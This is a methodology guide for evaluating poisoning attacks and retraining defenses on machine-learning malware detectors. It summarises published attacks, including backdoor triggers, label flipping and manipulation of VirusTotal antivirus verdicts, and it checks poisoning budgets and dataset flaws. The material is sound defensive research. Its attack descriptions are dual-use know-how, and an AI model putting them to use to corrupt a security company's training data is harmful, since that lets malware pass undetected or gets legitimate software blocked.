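# How to test data-poisoning attacks and retraining defenses on malware detectors

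## Malware detectors, poisoned training data and retraining

Malware is software written to do harm, for instance to steal data or to lock files until the owner pays. A malware detector is a program that classifies a file as malicious or benign. Traditional detectors compare each file with a database of signatures, the identifying marks of malware that analysts have already confirmed. Ling, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* that such detectors find only malware that somebody has collected before. Learned detectors instead use a large number of labeled examples to infer what separates malicious files from benign ones, so they can flag a file that nobody has seen.

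An attacker can also exploit the training examples. Data poisoning means corrupting a model's training data, by changing labels or by adding or altering samples, so that the trained model fails. A retraining defense is meant to undo the harm by removing, relabeling or reweighting suspect training data, or by repairing the model, and then retraining in full or in part. Readers need some knowledge of how a detector classifies software and where its labels come from to judge an experiment that tests such a defense against poisoning.

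### From a file to a verdict

Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014) built Drebin, a detector for Android malware that is simple enough to follow by hand. Drebin examines an app without running it. It collects strings from the app's code and from its manifest, the file in which an app declares what it needs. These strings include the permissions the app requests, the network addresses in its code and its API calls (calls to functions that the operating system provides). The apps in the study contained roughly 545,000 different strings. Drebin turns each app into a list with an entry for each of these strings, which is 1 if the app contains the string and 0 if it doesn't. This list is the feature vector, and each entry is a feature.

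Training gives every feature *s* a weight *w*ₛ. The score of an app *x* is the sum of the weights of the features it contains:

*f*(*x*) = Σ *w*ₛ, over all features *s* in *x*.

The detector labels an app malicious if its score exceeds a threshold *t*, and benign otherwise. For FakeInstaller, a malware family that secretly sends expensive text messages, the five features with the largest weights had average weights of 1.12, 0.84, 0.57, 0.52 and 0.50. Four of them concern text messaging or telephone hardware, and the fifth is permission to read the phone's state. Together they add 3.55 to the score. Features typical of benign apps can have negative weights, which lower the score.

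The weights come from a linear support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the malicious and benign training examples. The score equals the threshold on this decision boundary. If the boundary moves, some files get a different verdict even though the files themselves haven't changed.

More recent detectors work the same way but use different features and models. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) describe a dataset of 3.2 million files in which a vector of 2,568 numbers represents each Windows program. The numbers cover header fields (the entries at the start of a program that tell Windows how to load it), the frequencies of byte values, suspicious strings and details of the digital signature. The detector they trained on this dataset computes its score by adding the outputs of 500 small decision trees, whereas Drebin adds individual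 weights. Both detectors use static features, which can be extracted without running the file. Others use dynamic features, which an analyst records by running the file in an isolated environment and watching what it does to files, memory and the network.

### Where the labels come from

Training a malware detector requires knowing which examples are malicious, and hardly anyone has the time to label them by hand. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (Raff and Nicholas, 2020) cites a figure of around 10 hours for an expert to characterize one malicious program. The antivirus company Kaspersky detected an average of half a million malicious files a day in 2025. At 10 hours each, one day's files would occupy 625,000 analysts for an eight-hour shift. This is surely an overestimate, since many malicious files are slight variants of one another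 and a yes-or-no verdict takes less work than a full description, but hand labeling would still be impractical at this scale after any plausible correction.

Researchers therefore borrow the verdicts of existing antivirus products, usually through VirusTotal, a service that runs each submitted file through about 70 antivirus engines. The engines can disagree. *MH-1M* (2025), which presents a dataset of 1.34 million Android apps, gives the example of a file that 34 of 72 engines flag. Researchers use different rules to turn that count into a label. Arp and colleagues consulted ten scanners and called an app malicious if at least two flagged it. Joyce and colleagues call a file benign if no engine flags it and malicious if at least five engines without known business ties do, and they discard the rest. Raff and Nicholas list other studies that set the threshold at four engines, or at 30% of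 them.

A file that exactly three engines flag is benign under the four-engine rule, absent from EMBER2024, and malicious under Drebin's rule if two of those three engines are among the chosen ten. Every cutoff involves a tradeoff, because a stricter one makes the malicious labels more trustworthy but, as *MH-1M* reports, leaves considerably more malware unlabeled.

Labels also change over time. EMBER2024 includes a set of 6,315 files that no engine flagged at first but that enough engines flagged at least 30 days later to be labeled malicious. A researcher who labeled them on the first day would have mislabeled all of them as benign, with no attacker involved. The "clean" data in a poisoning experiment is therefore rarely free of label errors, and the experiment measures the harm that poisoning adds to those errors.

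### Four outcomes and two rates

By convention, "positive" means malicious. A verdict has four possible outcomes: the detector flags malware (a true positive), misses malware (a false negative), flags a benign file (a false positive) or passes a benign file (a true negative). Arp and colleagues tested Drebin on about a third of their data at a time, or roughly 1,850 malicious and 41,000 benign apps. Drebin detected 94% of the malware with 1% false positives, which gives approximately the following counts.

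| | Flagged as malicious | Passed as benign |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious apps (1,850) | 1,740 true positives | 110 false negatives |
| Benign apps (41,000) | 410 false positives | 40,590 true negatives |

The detection rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of malware that the detector flags, here 1,740 out of 1,850. The false positive rate is the share of benign files that the detector wrongly flags, here 410 out of 41,000, or 1%. Even at that rate, nearly one alarm in five in this table is false, because benign files far outnumber malicious ones.

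Lowering the threshold catches more malware but also raises more false alarms, so a detection rate means little without the matching false positive rate. The detector that Joyce and colleagues trained finds 94.48% of the malware in their test set at a false positive rate of 1%. Whether 1% is tolerable depends on the use. Arp and colleagues thought it was tolerable for a phone, since the average American smartphone had only 41 apps in 2012. Joyce and colleagues observe that many detection tasks need a rate below 0.1%. A poisoning attack that triples the false alarms without changing the detection rate could make a detector as useless as an attack that stops it from detecting malware.

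### Kinds of poisoning, by goal and by means

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) separates three goals an attacker may have in corrupting a model such as a malware detector. Testing for each goal requires different measurements.

An availability attack aims to worsen the detector's overall performance. NIST notes that ordinary performance figures usually reveal it, since the damage is large and spread over many files. A targeted attack aims to make the detector misclassify particular files, perhaps a single program that the attacker means to release, and may barely change the overall detection rate. A backdoor attack uses poisoned data to train the detector to misclassify any file carrying a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The detector can still perform normally on files without the trigger, so an evaluation that reports only the detection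 rate and the false positive rate on ordinary files would miss the attack.

Poisoning attacks also differ in what the attacker can change. An attacker who can change labels may flip them, so that malware is labeled benign or benign files are labeled malware. Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam (2023), in *Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector*, did this to 10% and then 20% of a training set. They remark that with only two classes, such an attack can be called either targeted or untargeted. Under the definitions used here, it is an availability attack because they did not choose particular files for the detector to misclassify. An attacker without access to existing records may still be able to add new samples.

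In a clean-label attack, the attacker supplies files but does not control their labels, so the poisoned samples keep the labels they would normally receive. NIST gives malware as its example, because anyone can submit a file to a platform that collects threats, and antivirus engines then label it. Although the label is clean, the attacker has still chosen or altered the file to mislead the learner. Any of these means can in principle serve any of the goals, and researchers have demonstrated clean-label backdoors against malware detectors.

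Poisoning alters the training data, whereas evasion leaves that data alone and alters a file at test time so that the trained detector misclassifies it. The altered file must still open, run and do its harm, which makes evasion harder with programs than with images. Backdoor attacks resemble evasion in one respect, because the attacker must also put the trigger into a file at test time. Testers can distinguish the two by running the same file through a clean model, which is a detector trained on the same data without the poison. If the clean model also misclassifies the file, the file is evasive and the error should not be attributed to the poison.

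### Two flipped labels among ten files

A toy example shows how poisoned training data moves a decision boundary. Suppose a detector uses one feature, the number of suspicious API calls in a file, and learns from ten files. The five benign files contain 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 such calls, and the five malicious files contain 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The detector picks the cutoff that makes the fewest errors on the training labels, or the midpoint if a range of cutoffs ties. With correct labels, the cutoff is 5.5, and the detector flags all five malicious files and no benign ones.

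Now an attacker labels the files with 6 and 7 calls as benign. The learner chooses a cutoff of 7.5 because it fits the new labels perfectly. The detector now misses two of the five malicious files, but its training accuracy doesn't reveal these errors because it is measured against the altered labels.

Had the attacker flipped the files with 9 and 10 calls, nothing would have happened. The old cutoff of 5.5 makes two mistakes on those labels, every other cutoff makes more, and the boundary stays where it was. The choice of learner matters too. A cruder one might put its cutoff halfway between the average benign file and the average malicious file:

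| Training labels | Fewest mistakes: cutoff | Malware flagged | Halfway between averages: cutoff | Malware flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 5.5 | 5 of 5 | 5.5 | 5 of 5 |
| Files 6 and 7 flipped | 7.5 | 3 of 5 | 6.5 | 4 of 5 |
| Files 9 and 10 flipped | 5.5 | 5 of 5 | 5.9 | 5 of 5 |

Both attacks poison 2 of the 10 files in the training set, a poisoning rate of 20%, but the harm ranges from none to two-fifths of the malware. These numbers don't apply to real detectors, which have thousands of features and far more data. Even for real detectors, though, the poisoning rate is not enough to describe an attack without also knowing which samples the attacker chose and what kind of model was trained on them.

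### What retraining can repair

Most retraining defenses first look for samples that seem out of place. According to NIST, cleaning training data is based on the idea that poisoned samples typically differ from ordinary ones. That is plausible for crude attacks but much less so for careful ones. Other defenses start from the trained model, prune or adjust the parts that seem responsible for the bad behavior, and train it further.

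In the toy example, suppose a defense finds both flipped files and deletes them. The remaining training data has benign files with up to 5 calls and malicious files with 8 or more, so the learner sets its cutoff midway, at 6.5. The detector catches the file with 7 calls again but still misses the one with 6, because deletion removed the two examples that were needed to place the cutoff. Relabeling them correctly would restore the cutoff to 5.5. If the defense also mislabeled the benign file with 5 calls as malicious, the cutoff would fall to 4.5, and the detector would flag all the malware along with one benign file in five.

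Adversarial retraining, more often called adversarial training, has a similar name but defends against evasion. The defender generates evasive examples, adds them to the training data with their correct labels, and trains on the mixture so that the detector will withstand similar files at test time. NIST lists it among the more resilient defenses against evasion but warns that it takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary files. The procedure doesn't look for corrupted samples, so it would leave both false labels in the poisoned toy data. When a paper reports success with "retraining", the word may refer to either method, and good results against evasive files are not evidence that a defense can clean up poisoned data.

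An experiment on a retraining defense therefore needs at least three detectors: the clean model, the poisoned model trained on the poisoned data with no defense, and the defended model produced by applying the defense. In the toy case, the clean model flags all five malicious files and the poisoned model flags three. If the defense deletes the flipped samples, the defended model flags four, so deletion undoes half of the damage, and it adds no false alarms. Relabeling too many samples undoes all of the damage but results in a false positive rate of 20%. These results don't apply to an attacker who chooses other files or knows which defense is used. The experiment has to measure how much of the damage a defense undoes, with what side effects, and against which attacker.

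## Setting the attacker's goal, access and budget

Anyone testing a retraining defense has to choose a threat model, which is a description of the attacker the defense will face. For data poisoning, the threat model specifies what the attacker wants, how much control they have over labels, whether they can alter real files, what they know about the detector, and how many samples they can contribute. Published experiments differ on all five, so their headline success rates are rarely directly comparable.

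### What the attacker stands to gain

An attacker's goal is realistic if somebody would benefit from it. Malware authors benefit when a detector passes their own programs, but they have less obvious reason to help other people's malware. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) therefore presents a backdoor attack whose trigger is meant to work only in combination with traits that one malware family already shares. The detector should still flag malware from other families that carries the trigger.

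The attack was tested on a dataset of 149,534 apps, with each of ten Android malware families in turn as the protected family. Depending on the family, 74% to 98% of its triggered malware passed as benign, counting only files that the clean model detects. The same triggers let through 9% to 66% of other families' malware, so the attack was far more selective for some families than for others. Pooling all triggered malware into one attack success rate would understate such an attack, because the protected family is a small part of the pool.

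Other attackers want false alarms. A company might want a competitor's app blocked. Kozák and Jureček (2025), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, altered harmless Windows programs so that detectors would flag them, and found that these files did more damage than altered malware when used to poison training data. An experiment that covers this goal needs benign targets as well as malicious ones, because a defense could restore the detection rate without removing the false alarms. It is less clear who benefits from general sabotage, although users may well switch off a detector that keeps raising false alarms.

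### Who assigns the labels

To flip any label they choose, an attacker needs access to the dataset itself, perhaps as an insider. Aryal and colleagues simulated this with random flips on a dataset of 216,352 Windows files, using 85% of them for training. Flipping 10% or 20% of the training labels meant about 18,400 or 36,800 false labels. Few intruders could do that unnoticed, so the experiment is better read as a stress test for bad labels than as a likely attack.

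The results also show why a detector needs to be accurate before it is poisoned. The accuracy of logistic regression, a simple linear model, fell as expected, from 92.3% on clean data to 83.3% with 10% false labels and 77.6% with 20%. But the accuracy of a small neural network rose from 71.9% to 83.3% when 10% of the labels were false, and a support vector machine did better with 20% false labels than with 10%. Aryal and colleagues attribute such gains to unguided label flipping. Weak baselines and chance are at least as plausible as explanations, because they trained each of the eight models only once per condition and hardly tuned them. It is hard to judge the effect of poisoning on a model as inaccurate as their decision tree, which classified 59.7% of the clean test files correctly, when calling every file malware would have scored about 65%.

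Random label flips represent an attacker who doesn't choose which labels to change. Guided attacks flip the labels expected to do the most damage, chosen for instance with a clustering score called the silhouette. Good results against random flips are therefore weak evidence of robustness, and sometimes they come from a task other than detection. Bhargava and Stamp (2025), in *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, flipped from 10% to 100% of the labels and found that the accuracy of a support vector machine barely changed until more than 60% were false. But their models sorted malware into seven families, so the right label can remain the most common even when most labels are false. If 60% of a family's labels are false and spread evenly over the other six families, each wrong family gets 10% and the right one keeps 40%. In a two-class detector, false labels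 outnumber true ones as soon as the rate passes 50%.

Clean-label attacks require less access. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2021) assume the attacker uploads benign files containing a trigger to a public platform where a security company gets its training data. A detector trained on these files learns to treat the trigger as a sign of harmless software.

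Two attacks from 2026 fall between flipping labels and leaving them alone, because the attacker manipulates the antivirus engines that assign the labels. One of them, AndroVenom (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, *Trust Under Siege*), adds a small piece of content that antivirus engines recognize as malicious to a part of a benign Android app that common feature extractors ignore. This changes the app's label without changing its feature vector. When the researchers uploaded 160 such apps to VirusTotal, at least one engine flagged every app, and an average of 13 out of 62 engines flagged each one. As a control, they also submitted 20,284 apps that they had unpacked and rebuilt in the same way without the added content. No engine flagged any of these, which rules out the rebuilding as the cause.

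*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind Jigsaw Puzzle) presents an attack on Windows malware detectors called Bi-Iocane. It makes small changes to the bytes that antivirus engines rely on, and aims to give malware benign labels and benign files malicious ones. On VirusTotal, 30 altered benign files went from no detections to an average of 25.9, enough for a malicious label under the usual rules. Thirty altered malware files fell from an average of 52.4 detections to 29.4, which is still enough for a malicious label. The VirusTotal results therefore support the false-alarm half of the attack, but the half that hides malware worked fully only in a simulated service with 13 engines.

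Both teams assume that the mislabeled files will reach a developer's training set. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the developer might keep them out by checking where files come from, removing near-duplicates or rescanning old files.

### From feature vectors to working files

Many poisoning experiments alter only the feature vector, which is convenient because the experimenter can overwrite some of its entries directly. But an attacker has to submit files, and there may be no file that matches the new vector.

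One reason is that features depend on each other. A Windows program consists of sections, and a detector may count both the total and the writable ones, but no real program can match a vector with four sections and five writable ones. Other features can change in only one direction, because an attacker can usually make a program bigger but may break it by removing parts. Many detectors also hash an unlimited variety of strings into a fixed number of counters, and it is extremely difficult to edit a program so that a chosen counter takes a chosen value.

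Severi and colleagues could directly edit, in real files, only 35 of the 2,351 features in EMBER, the predecessor of the EMBER2024 dataset. They could edit just 17 of those without changing other features. An attack limited to these 17 had to poison 2% of the training set to do about as well against a tree-based detector as an unrestricted attack did with 1%.

Android apps raise a similar problem. Jigsaw Puzzle obtains each feature of its trigger by transplanting working code from benign apps, and this code usually brings in other features, called side-effect features. The paper reports that the attack still worked in real apps but became slightly easier to detect, a change that tests on feature vectors alone would have missed.

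How strictly a modified file must keep working depends on its role. Malware that carries a trigger must still work, as in evasion. A poisoned training file only has to get its label and be collected, so Bi-Iocane does not require its training files to work. Its targets are unaltered programs, which gives it an advantage over a backdoor because the attacker doesn't have to edit anything they later release.

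Experiments on vectors can still show what a detector learns from poison. In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) kept the trigger's features fixed and varied only their values and the benign files that carry them. All the comparisons use a 1% poisoning rate. On the 64-bit Windows programs of EMBER2024, the average attack success rate ranged from 2.7% to 99.1%. Rare values worked best, but they made the poisoned files so conspicuous that a standard outlier-detection method caught all of them. A less conspicuous choice of values achieved 92.7% success, and the same method caught only 29% of the poisoned files.

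A defense that appears to work against triggers with rare values may fail against triggers with common ones at the same poisoning rate. Utomo and colleagues used only features that are comparatively safe to edit, but they built no working programs, so it is still unknown how many of these triggers an attacker could use.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model and its training data. This is rarely realistic for a commercial detector, but it helps estimate the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the detector's output. Some attackers fall between the two. They train a substitute model on public data and hope that what works against the substitute also works against the real detector.

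Experiments by Severi and colleagues show how much the attacker's access and budget matter. They choose triggers with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributes to a verdict. With full knowledge and a free choice of features, the attacker got more than 97% of triggered malware past a tree-based detector by poisoning 1% of the training set (6,000 of 600,000 files). At the same poisoning rate, success fell to about 55% when the attacker could change only the 17 editable features and could only query the model. It fell to about 11% when the attacker also had to use a substitute model of another type, had only a fifth of the training data and used a stealthier trigger. At a 4% poisoning rate, this weakest attacker got about 40% of triggered malware through.

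Limiting the attacker's access to training data can weaken an attack much more for one malware family than for another. When the attacker had only a tenth of the training data, Jigsaw Puzzle's success rate fell from 98% to 95% for one family and from 95% to 49% for another. Someone who tests only one family could conclude either that limited access barely affects the attack or that it severely weakens it.

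AndroVenom requires no access to the detector, but the attacker must know which parts of an app the detector ignores. Bi-Iocane doesn't require that knowledge and needs only the verdicts of antivirus engines, which anyone can obtain. Neither attack accounts for the defense. An attacker who knows the defense can mount an adaptive attack, which needs a separate test.

### How much poison, and out of what

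The published budgets are hard to compare until they are written as counts:

| Study | Goal | Labels | Poison in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aryal and colleagues | Availability | Attacker flips them at random | About 18,400 or 36,800 of 183,900 files (10% or 20%) |
| Severi and colleagues | Backdoor for any malware | Clean | 6,000 files for a training set of 600,000 (1%) |
| Utomo and colleagues | Backdoor for any malware | Clean | 1%, with no count given |
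| Yang and colleagues, Jigsaw Puzzle | Backdoor for one family | Clean | About 100 files for a training set of 100,000 (0.1%) |
| Lan and colleagues, AndroVenom | Availability | False, through antivirus engines | 328 to 6,575 of 32,900 apps (1% to 20%) |
| Lan and colleagues, AndroVenom | Targeted, one benign app | False, through antivirus engines | 5 to 1,000 copies (5 are 0.015%) |
| Yang and colleagues, Bi-Iocane | Targeted, 60 files | False, through antivirus engines | 5 to 100 near-copies of each target |

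Severi and colleagues estimate that security companies train on tens to hundreds of millions of files. Poisoning 1% of a training set of 100 million files would take a million uploads. An attacker may not need that many, since some attacks may depend more on the number of poisoned files than on their share. An experiment that uses only one size of training set can't show which matters more.

A reported percentage can also refer to the wrong total. Lan and colleagues describe their poisoning rates as shares of the benign apps in the training set, but the 328 apps they call 1% are 1% of the whole training set. Half of that set is malware, so 328 apps are about 2% of the benign apps. At their highest rate, 20%, about 40% of the benign apps carry a false label.

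For their targeted attack, Lan and colleagues chose TikTok and simulated altered copies of it as feature vectors labeled malicious. With detection thresholds set for a 1% false positive rate, five copies made a linear and a tree-based detector flag the real app in all ten repetitions. At a 0.1% rate, five copies never worked on either detector, and even 1,000 failed against the linear one. Five copies still succeeded at 0.1% against two detectors built on other kinds of features, in 80% and 90% of the repetitions. Whether the small budget in the paper's abstract is enough therefore depends on the detector and its threshold, and all the evidence for it comes from one app.

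Bi-Iocane is the clearest example of why an attacker's budget should be reported relative to the size of the training set. Yang and colleagues used 241,070 Windows files, 70% of them for training, and tested eight detectors, ranging from models of header fields to networks that process a program as an image. They picked 60 targets, half malware and half benign, and added mislabeled near-copies of each to the training data. With the largest number of copies and labels from the 13 engines, the retrained detectors misclassified 92.08% of the targets on average.

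Performance on clean test files hardly changed. The average F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 97.43% to 97.37%. The 60 targets are only about 0.12% of a test set of roughly 48,200 files, so a detector could misjudge all of them and its score would barely drop. Yang and colleagues also tried six defenses, and the attack still succeeded for 82.14% of the targets under the strongest one. That defense removed the 5% of files in each class that it ranked most suspicious, which was more than enough to remove all the poison if the ranking had been correct.

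The abstract of *Weaponizing Ground Truth* gives the budget as 0.06% per target. The total budget is 3.711%, about 60 times as much, and the average of 92.08% was measured at this total. Yang and colleagues also poisoned the data for a single target at a time, using one malware file and one benign program as targets. At the largest budget, all eight detectors misclassified both. A total budget of 0.06% can therefore work, but the evidence comes from only two programs.

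The total of 3.711% doesn't quite follow from the description. Yang and colleagues define the poisoning ratio as the number of poisoned files divided by the number of clean and poisoned files combined. The clean training set has 168,749 files (70% of 241,070), and 60 targets with 100 files each make 6,000 poisoned files. That gives 3.43% by their formula, or 3.56% if one divides by the clean files alone.

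A different count does fit. Suppose that each target contributes one mislabeled file plus the stated number of copies, and that there are 62 targets:

| Copies per target | Poisoned files, 62 × (copies + 1) | Reported total | Divided by clean files | Divided by clean plus poisoned files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 372 | 0.220% | 0.220% | 0.220% |
| 10 | 682 | 0.404% | 0.404% | 0.403% |
| 25 | 1,612 | 0.955% | 0.955% | 0.946% |
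| 50 | 3,162 | 1.874% | 1.874% | 1.839% |
| 100 | 6,262 | 3.711% | 3.711% | 3.578% |

Dividing the number of poison files by the number of clean files reproduces all five totals. From 50 to 100 copies, the reported total grows by a factor of 1.980, or 101/51, in proportion to the poison. If the denominator also included the poison, the total would grow by less. The identity of the two extra targets is less certain, but they might be the two programs from the single-target tests.

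Here the discrepancy is small and doesn't affect the success rates. It grows with the budget, however. If *r* is the poison divided by the clean data, its share of the final training set is

*q* = *r* / (1 + *r*).

When *r* is 20%, the added files make up 16.7% of the final training set, and when *r* is 100%, they make up 50%. Flipping labels without adding files leaves the size of the training set unchanged, so the two percentages are the same. A comparison between label flips and added files should therefore use the share of the final training set for both.

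### Choosing the rates to test

Testing a single poisoning rate doesn't show where an attack begins to work or where a defense begins to fail. Aryal and colleagues started at 10%, by which point most of their detectors had already deteriorated. The experimenter should start with no poisoned files, then add a small number and roughly triple it at each step, up to the most that the assumed attacker could contribute. With 100,000 clean training files, the experimenter could add 0, 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 poisoned files. The last two amounts are 0.99% and 2.91% of the final training set.

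The experimenter should test the clean model, trained with zero poison, on the same targets or triggered files as the poisoned models, because it may misclassify some of them anyway. Each larger set of poison should contain the smaller ones, so that a change in the results reflects the amount of poison and not a different selection of files. If there are several targets, the experimenter should vary the number of targets separately from the number of copies per target. The 60-target tests of Bi-Iocane did not vary these separately.

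Every result should then appear with the number of poisoned files, the number of clean files, the poisoned share of the final training set, the number of targets and the number of copies of each target. For the largest Bi-Iocane test, using the count that fits, these would be 6,262 poisoned files, 168,749 clean files, a 3.578% poisoned share, 62 targets and 101 files per target.

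## Choosing datasets and checking their labels

An experiment's supposedly clean starting data can have faults besides wrong labels. Some public malware datasets contain many copies of the same program, and some share files with other datasets. These faults can make an attack look weaker or a defense look stronger than it is, so the experimenter should check for them before adding any poison.

### The main collections

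The older Android collections are the Malware Genome Project, Contagio and Drebin, which Arp and colleagues assembled to test their detector. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) draws a much larger dataset from AndroZoo, which stores Android apps for research and records how many VirusTotal engines flag each one.

*EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) was an early large benchmark for Windows programs. EMBER 2018 added newer files that are harder to classify, and EMBER2024 covers six file types, including Android apps. *SOREL-20M* (Harang and Rudd, 2020) describes nearly 20 million files from the security companies Sophos and ReversingLabs. *BODMAS* (Yang, Ciptadi and colleagues, 2021), produced with the company Blue Hexagon, is a smaller dataset with timestamped malware and carefully checked family names.

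| Dataset | Period | Malware / benign | Label source | Date of each file | Available data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin (Android) | Aug 2010 to Oct 2012 | 5,560 / 123,453 | At least 2 of 10 scanners | Unverified | Raw malware |
| Malware Genome (Android) | 2010 to 2011 (unverified) | 1,260 / none (unverified) | Unverified | Unverified | Raw malware (unverified) |
| Contagio (Android) | 2011 to 2018 | 11,960 / 16,800 | Unverified | Unverified | Raw files |
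| LAMDA (Android) | 2013 to 2025, without 2015 | 369,906 / 638,475 | VirusTotal: at least 4 engines, or none | Month | Features; raw apps through AndroZoo |
| EMBER 2018 (Windows) | 95% from 2018 | 400,000 / 400,000, plus 200,000 unlabeled | VirusTotal | Month | Features |
| EMBER2024 (six file types) | Sep 2023 to Dec 2024 | 1,622,315 / 1,616,000 | VirusTotal: at least 5 unrelated engines, or none | First upload | Features; raw files through VirusTotal |
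| SOREL-20M (Windows) | Jan 2017 to Apr 2019 | 9,919,251 / 9,470,626 | Several sources, combined in-house | First sighting | Features; disarmed malware |
| BODMAS (Windows) | Aug 2019 to Sep 2020 | 57,293 / 77,142 | Vendor verdicts for most family names | Yes | Features; raw malware |

The figures for the older Android sets are the least certain. The Contagio counts come from a survey, *Generative Adversarial Networks for Malware Detection* (2023), and the Genome figures are the ones usually quoted. For Drebin, the survey's counts add up to 129,013 apps, but *DAEMON* (2020) gives 131,611. Anyone using these sets should count the files in their own copy.

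The share of malware that an attacker can mislabel at a given poisoning rate depends on the class ratio. In Drebin, 1% of all apps is about 1,290, enough to mislabel 23% of the malware. In a balanced dataset such as EMBER2024, the same rate is enough to mislabel 2% of the malware. The ratio can also differ between the training and test sets. In the split that Harang and Rudd recommend, malware makes up 60% of the training files but only 32% of the test files.

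The available data limits which attacks an experimenter can test. Flipping labels requires only features and labels, but a clean-label backdoor like that of Severi and colleagues requires editing benign files. Most of the Windows collections leave these files out because copyright often prevents sharing them. Experimenters can instead download the original EMBER2024 files from VirusTotal or the LAMDA apps from AndroZoo, but both services require an account with suitable access.

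### Datasets that share files

Drebin contains all the malware from the Genome project, according to both *DAEMON* and *Identification of Significant Permissions for Efficient Android Malware Detection* (2021). If the usual figure for Genome's size is correct, almost a quarter of Drebin's malware comes from Genome.

Drebin contains all the malware in Genome, but researchers use the two as separate tests. For example, Taheri, Javidan and colleagues (2019) evaluated their defenses on Drebin, Contagio and Genome in *On Defending Against Label Flipping Attacks on Malware Detection Systems*. If a defense does well on both Drebin and Genome, the Genome result adds little evidence. The problem is worse if somebody tunes a defense on Drebin and then confirms it on Genome, because all of Genome's malware was already available during tuning.

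To check for overlap between datasets, the experimenter can compare SHA-256 hashes, which identify a file's exact contents. Harang and Rudd changed two header fields in each SOREL-20M malware file so that it can't run, but they list each file under the hash of the original. Someone who hashes the disarmed files will find no matches with other datasets, even if those datasets contain the originals.

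Comparing hashes also misses near-copies, because changing a single byte gives a file a new hash. The experimenter should therefore also look for identical feature vectors across datasets that use the same feature format. EMBER 2018, SOREL-20M and BODMAS all use version 2 of the EMBER features, which makes this comparison easy.

### Copies within a dataset

*On Impact of Semantically Similar Apps in Android Malware Datasets* (2021) reports that almost 50% of Drebin's malicious apps are exact copies of others, based on their sequences of code instructions. These apps may still differ in their images or other contents. *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (2022) reports similar duplication in another Android dataset, where removing exact duplicates eliminated almost half of the malware but far fewer of the benign apps.

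Duplicate files tend to make a defense that compares each file with its nearest neighbors look better than it is when labels are flipped at random, because random flips usually hit only some of the copies. Suppose the training data contains ten identical malicious apps. If the attacker flips the label of one, the other nine still have the right label, so most detectors will hardly change and the defense will easily find the false label. If the attacker flips all ten, the neighbors agree on the false label and the defense will probably miss it.

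Duplicate files in the test data exaggerate the effects of attacks and defenses. If 40 of 100 malicious test files are copies of one program, a poisoned model that misclassifies that program loses 40 percentage points of its detection rate. A defense that corrects this one error regains all 40 points.

Joyce and colleagues removed near-duplicates from EMBER2024 with TLSH, a fingerprint that changes only a little when a file changes a little. They discarded a file if its fingerprint was within a distance of 30 of the fingerprint of any file they had already chosen from the same week. They didn't compare files from different weeks, so a program that reappears slightly altered every week could still be in the dataset up to 64 times.

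The selection of files for EMBER 2018 also reduced duplicates and removed the worst outliers, according to *EMBER Improvements* (2019), a CAMLIS conference talk abstract. Having fewer duplicates is useful, but removing outliers could make a defense that deletes unusual files look better than it is, because it has fewer odd but legitimate files to delete by mistake.

The experimenter should remove duplicates before adding poison. Removing them afterwards would act as a defense, especially against attacks that rely on near-copies, such as Bi-Iocane, and should be tested as one. Because real collections contain many copies, repeating the main comparison with the duplicates left in is worthwhile to see whether they change the ranking of defenses.

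### Malware and benign files from different places

Anderson and Roth describe source bias in the Adobe Malware Classifier. Its developers trained it on about 100,000 malicious and 16,000 benign files, but most of the benign files were part of Windows itself. The classifier seems to have learned to separate Windows components from everything else. When Anderson and Roth ran it on their own test files, it raised an extremely large number of false alarms and missed a lot of malware.

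A difference in dates between the malware and the benign apps can do similar harm. *Android Malware Detection using Markov Chain Model of Application Behaviors* (2017) combines Drebin malware from 2012 or earlier with 10,024 benign apps downloaded from Google's store in 2016. A detector can separate these classes partly by recognizing changes in Android between those dates.

Even a dataset from a single repository can have this problem. In LAMDA, malware makes up 51% of the apps from 2013, but only 23 of the 44,663 apps from 2025. A detector trained on all the years together can learn to treat every recent app as benign.

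These shortcuts probably make defenses look too good. Suppose an experimenter labels a malicious app from 2011 as benign, while all the genuine benign apps date from 2016. A defense can then flag the app by its age without detecting anything malicious about it. A real attacker would submit current files, which wouldn't stand out by age.

Processing can leave traces too. If an experimenter extracts features from SOREL-20M's disarmed malware and adds benign files from elsewhere, the two altered header fields will be zero in all the malware, which practically reveals the label. Elastic, which hosts the older EMBER datasets, warns on their page that models give unpredictable results on features from a different version of the extraction software. If an experimenter uses a different version for the poisoned files than for the rest, a defense may detect the difference between versions instead of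 the poison.

Experimenters can look for such shortcuts by training a simple detector on only those features that indicate a file's age or origin, such as its compilation date or the Android version it was built for. If this detector separates malware from benign files well, they should match the two classes by month and source before continuing. They can also check the clean model's false positive rate on benign files from a second source.

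### Labels that were wrong before the attack

Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, measured how often antivirus labels change. They surveyed 115 papers that used VirusTotal and found that 104 read its verdicts only once. They then had 65 engines rescan 14,423 Windows files that were new to VirusTotal every day for more than a year.

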